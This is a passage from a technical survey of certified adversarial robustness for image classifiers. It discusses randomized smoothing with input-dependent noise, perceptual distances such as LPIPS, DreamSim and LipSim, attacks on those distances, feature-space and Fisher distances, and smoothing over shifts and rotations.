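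Sampling is part of the reason. With 10,000 noisy copies and 95% confidence, no radius can exceed about 2σ, and the median on MNIST at σ = 0.005 was exactly at this limit. A larger σ raises the limit, but it reduced accuracy too much. At σ = 0.05, accuracy was 74% and the median radius was zero.

Levine and Feizi also attacked the classifier, and it typically withstood changes about a hundred times as large as the certified ones. This gap may mean that the certificate is loose or that the attack was weak. An adversarially trained network, which has no certificate, did better against large changes. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applied the method to time series, where it gave some protection against small attacks but no reasonable defence against larger ones.

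All of these experiments used one σ for every image. Varying σ between images would be about as hard as before, because a worst-case classifier could still detect a small change in σ from the 784 noisy values in an MNIST image.

Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer (2018) point out in *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* that any coordinates representing the earth mover's distance as an ordinary Euclidean distance must distort some distances by a large factor, so using Gaussian noise in such coordinates cannot work well. They study a classifier that needs no coordinates. It assigns +1 to training examples of one class and −1 to those of the other, and extends these values to all other inputs as smoothly as possible.

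If the closest two examples from opposite classes are a distance s apart, the extended function f changes by at most 2/s per unit of distance. Its sign, and so the class, cannot change within a distance |f(x)|s/2 of x. This gives a certificate in any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, without noise or sampling. But the prediction depends only on distances to stored examples, so the classifier can be accurate only if the distance separates the classes well.

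### Distances that match human judgements

Perceptual distances use a trained network to compare images. The best known is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compute it in four steps:

1. Run both images through a convolutional network and record the output of every layer.
2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of values to length 1.
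3. Divide each layer by the square root of its number of positions and join all the layers into one long list, φ(x).
4. Take the Euclidean distance between the two lists, ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖.

To check LPIPS distance against human vision, they showed people about 2,800 pairs of images, many of them an original and an attacked copy, and asked whether the two were the same. When LPIPS was computed with AlexNet, an early convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the average distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference, across seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. Even when the network had random weights, LPIPS matched people's judgments better than pixel distance did.

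They then trained classifiers on attacks limited by LPIPS. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The last column counts an image only if the classifier withstands all four kinds of attack on it. The first kind limits pixel distance, the second limits the largest change to any value, the third moves pixels around, and the fourth changes colours.

| Training attacks | Unaltered images | Pixel distance up to 1 | Moved pixels | All four attacks |
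|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited by pixel distance | 85.0 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| Worst of the four kinds each time | 84.0 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 21.4 |
| Limited by LPIPS from AlexNet | 71.6 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 27.8 |
| Limited by LPIPS from the classifier itself | 82.4 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 21.9 |

Perceptual training protected classifiers against kinds of attack that were not used in training. But it was weaker than ordinary adversarial training against attacks limited by pixel distance, so it is no substitute when a user wants a guarantee in pixel distance. None of these figures is a certified guarantee. When Laidlaw and colleagues limited the attack by LPIPS, the best of these classifiers was only 9.8% accurate.

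### Attacks on the distance itself

A perceptual distance is the output of a neural network, so it can be attacked like any other network. *R-LPIPS* (2023) found that changing pixel values by at most 0.05 could make the LPIPS distance between two images with the same content large. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) attacked DreamSim, a newer distance that combines three vision transformers. After changes with a pixel distance of 1, ImageNet photographs were at an average DreamSim distance of 0.6 from their originals, about the distance between visibly different pictures.

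This matters for the neighbour-distance rule because the deployed classifier would recompute the neighbours for the altered image. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar search, which labels a picture as safe or unsafe by finding the most similar of 1,500 stored pictures. With an ordinary CLIP model, the search recognised 91.6% of unsafe pictures, but only 4.2% after an attack that changed each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255. If an attacker can choose an image's neighbours this easily, they can also choose the σ computed from those neighbours.

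Ghazanfari and colleagues built a distance with a proven L. LipSim uses a network f whose layers each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, scales its output to length 1 and computes

D(x, z) = 1 − f(x)·f(z).

The network f was trained to imitate DreamSim. The dot product f(x)·f(z) is 1 when the two outputs are the same. If x moves by δ, f(x) moves by at most ‖δ‖. Because f(z) has length 1, the dot product also changes by at most ‖δ‖, so L = 1.

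The usual test is to pick which of two variations of a reference image people found more similar to the reference. The table shows the percentage of correct choices that Croce and colleagues measured before and after an attack that changed the reference image by a pixel length of up to 3.

| Distance | Unaltered | Attacked | Proven L |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.9 | no |
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | no |
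| LipSim | 85.1 | 53.1 | yes |
| CLIP with adversarial training | 92.3 | 78.5 | no |

Adversarial training made CLIP agree better with people even on unaltered images, although such training normally reduces accuracy. In the search for unsafe pictures, a version with a different form of adversarial training still recognised 75.0% of them under attack. But a distance that withstands today's attacks does not thereby provide a value for L, which the certificate for a changing σ needs. LipSim has such a value, but its guarantees are modest. Ghazanfari and colleagues certified 66.4% of its choices against changes of length 0.14 and 23.5% against changes of length 0.42.

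LipSim meets the condition for the neighbour-distance rule, but it would hardly change σ. Its values lie between 0 and 2 for images of any size. With L = 1 and a semi-elasticity of r = 0.01, the noise scales of any two images could differ by a factor of at most e^0.02, or about 2%. Allowing a factor of two would require r = 0.35. For CIFAR-10-sized images with σ₀ = 0.5, that would reduce the certified radius by about 93%.

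DreamSim would do little better even if its exact L were known, because the attacks show that L is at least 0.6, which allows a range of at most 3.4%. Pixel distance allowed a wider range because it keeps growing, while these distances level off once two images have nothing in common. These distances could still help decide which images to group under one constant σ, where the limit on r does not apply.

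### Distances in a network's feature space

The last hidden layer of a classifier gives a much shorter description of an image. In the CIFAR-10 network that Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, used as an example, this layer has 64 values, called features. Only a linear step follows it, so the boundary between two classes is flat there, and a program can calculate the exact distance to it. If w_i and w_j are the weights for classes i and j, and b_i and b_j are constants, the distance from the features φ(x) to the plane where the two classes have equal scores is

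|(w_i − w_j)·φ(x) + b_i − b_j| / ‖w_i − w_j‖.

This exact distance looks like the missing ingredient for σ(x).

The geometry of feature space is also closer to what the neighbour-distance rule assumes. Yousefzadeh reports that most test images in feature space lie close to the region spanned by the training images and far from the boundaries, unlike in pixel space. But ambiguous images are close to a boundary and far from the training images, so the rule would give them more noise when they need less. Distance to the boundary would be a better guide to the noise level.

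But a distance in feature space does not determine a distance in pixel space. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) converts between them using the feature network's Lipschitz constant, L. A certified radius of ε in feature space becomes ε/L in the input, so with L = 50, a radius of 1 shrinks to 0.02. Without a limit on L, a tiny change to the image can move the features any distance. The method penalises the network during training whenever noisy copies of an image move the features too far. This encourages a small L but does not prove that L is small, because the penalty covers only sampled points.

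Most networks have a finite L. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has one, but ordinary training leaves its value unknown. Some networks do have a known L, and a certificate for them takes one evaluation instead of thousands on noisy copies, so there is less reason to use randomized smoothing with them.

Even if L were known, σ(x) would stay almost constant at r = 0.01. The feature distance divided by L is a lower bound on the pixel distance to the boundary, so a rule that uses it can vary σ no more than a rule that uses the exact pixel distance, and even that rule would barely vary σ at this r.

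### Circular distances

A distance taken from the classifier can also make a certificate nearly meaningless. Suppose a change of 0.1 in pixel distance, invisible to a person, makes the network misclassify a photograph. The change must have moved the features across a boundary, so it is large in feature distance. Such harmful changes are larger still when the network is more sensitive. A certificate in feature distance can therefore remain correct while leaving this attack outside its radius.

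Metrics that measure small steps by their effect on the network have the same problem. A pullback metric gives a small change δ the length ‖Jδ‖, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. Laidlaw and colleagues use this length to choose each step of one of their attacks. The Fisher information metric uses the class probabilities p_c instead, with the matrix

F(x) = Σ p_c ∇log p_c (∇log p_c)ᵀ,

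where the sum runs over the classes c and the length of δ is √(δᵀFδ). With ten classes, F can measure steps in at most nine directions at any image and gives all the others length zero.

For two classes we can work out the Fisher distance to the decision boundary. If the network gives the winning class probability p, the distance is

2 arcsin(√p) − π/2.

At p = 0.99 this is 1.37, at p = 0.9999 it is 1.55, and it never exceeds 1.57. It depends only on the network's confidence, so two images classified with 99.99% confidence both get 1.55, even if one is 0.1 from the boundary in pixel distance and the other is 2 away. Adversarial examples exploit overconfidence close to the boundary, so using this distance to set the noise level would give the most noise to some of the images that can tolerate the least.

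The circularity is less of a problem when the distance only chooses σ or helps with training, because something else then checks the result. The best σ depends on the network, so a measure taken from the network is a reasonable guide. The certificate in pixel distance remains valid if σ changes slowly enough. Laidlaw and colleagues trained classifiers using LPIPS computed from either the classifier's own features or AlexNet's. Classifiers that used their own features did worse on CIFAR-10 but better on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where they withstood all the fixed kinds of attack on 32.5% of images, compared with 25.5% for those that used AlexNet's.

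### Shifts, rotations and other transformations

The number of coordinates is smallest when the attacker can only transform the image, for example by shifting or rotating it. Two methods from 2021, TSS (transformation-specific smoothing) and DeformRS, add noise to the parameters of the transformation rather than to the pixel values.

For horizontal shifts, the program shifts the picture by many random amounts with standard deviation σ and takes the vote as usual. Shifting a picture by θ and then by ε is the same as shifting it once by θ + ε. An attacker who shifts the picture by θ therefore only moves the centre of the noise, and the proof of Cohen and colleagues applies with θ in place of δ. The answer cannot change while

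|θ| < σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 3 pixels and p_A = 0.99, the certificate covers shifts of up to about 7 pixels. Even a one-pixel shift can change an image by a pixel distance far larger than any certified radius in the earlier tables.

Rotations are harder because a program has to fill in pixel values between the grid points, so rotating twice by 10 degrees gives a slightly different picture from rotating once by 20. TSS bounds this error and subtracts it from the guarantee. DeformRS also covers more general deformations, in which the noise shifts each pixel's position.

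The dimension limit almost disappears for such attacks. Horizontal and vertical shifts together have only two parameters, so the noise scale could more than double before the certificate failed.

A rule could avoid the limit entirely by choosing σ from something that the transformation leaves unchanged. For example, if pixels that leave the picture on one side re-enter on the other, a shift moves each wave in the picture without changing its strength. A rule that depends only on these strengths gives every shifted copy of a picture the same σ. The noise is then constant over the set of attacks, so the ordinary formula holds. Two different pictures can still have noise scales that differ by any factor.

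This works only if the attacker does nothing except shift the picture. If the attacker also changes a few pixel values slightly, the image leaves the certified set, and σ can change. A certificate for both kinds of change would need noise on the pixel values too, which brings back all 3,072 dimensions.
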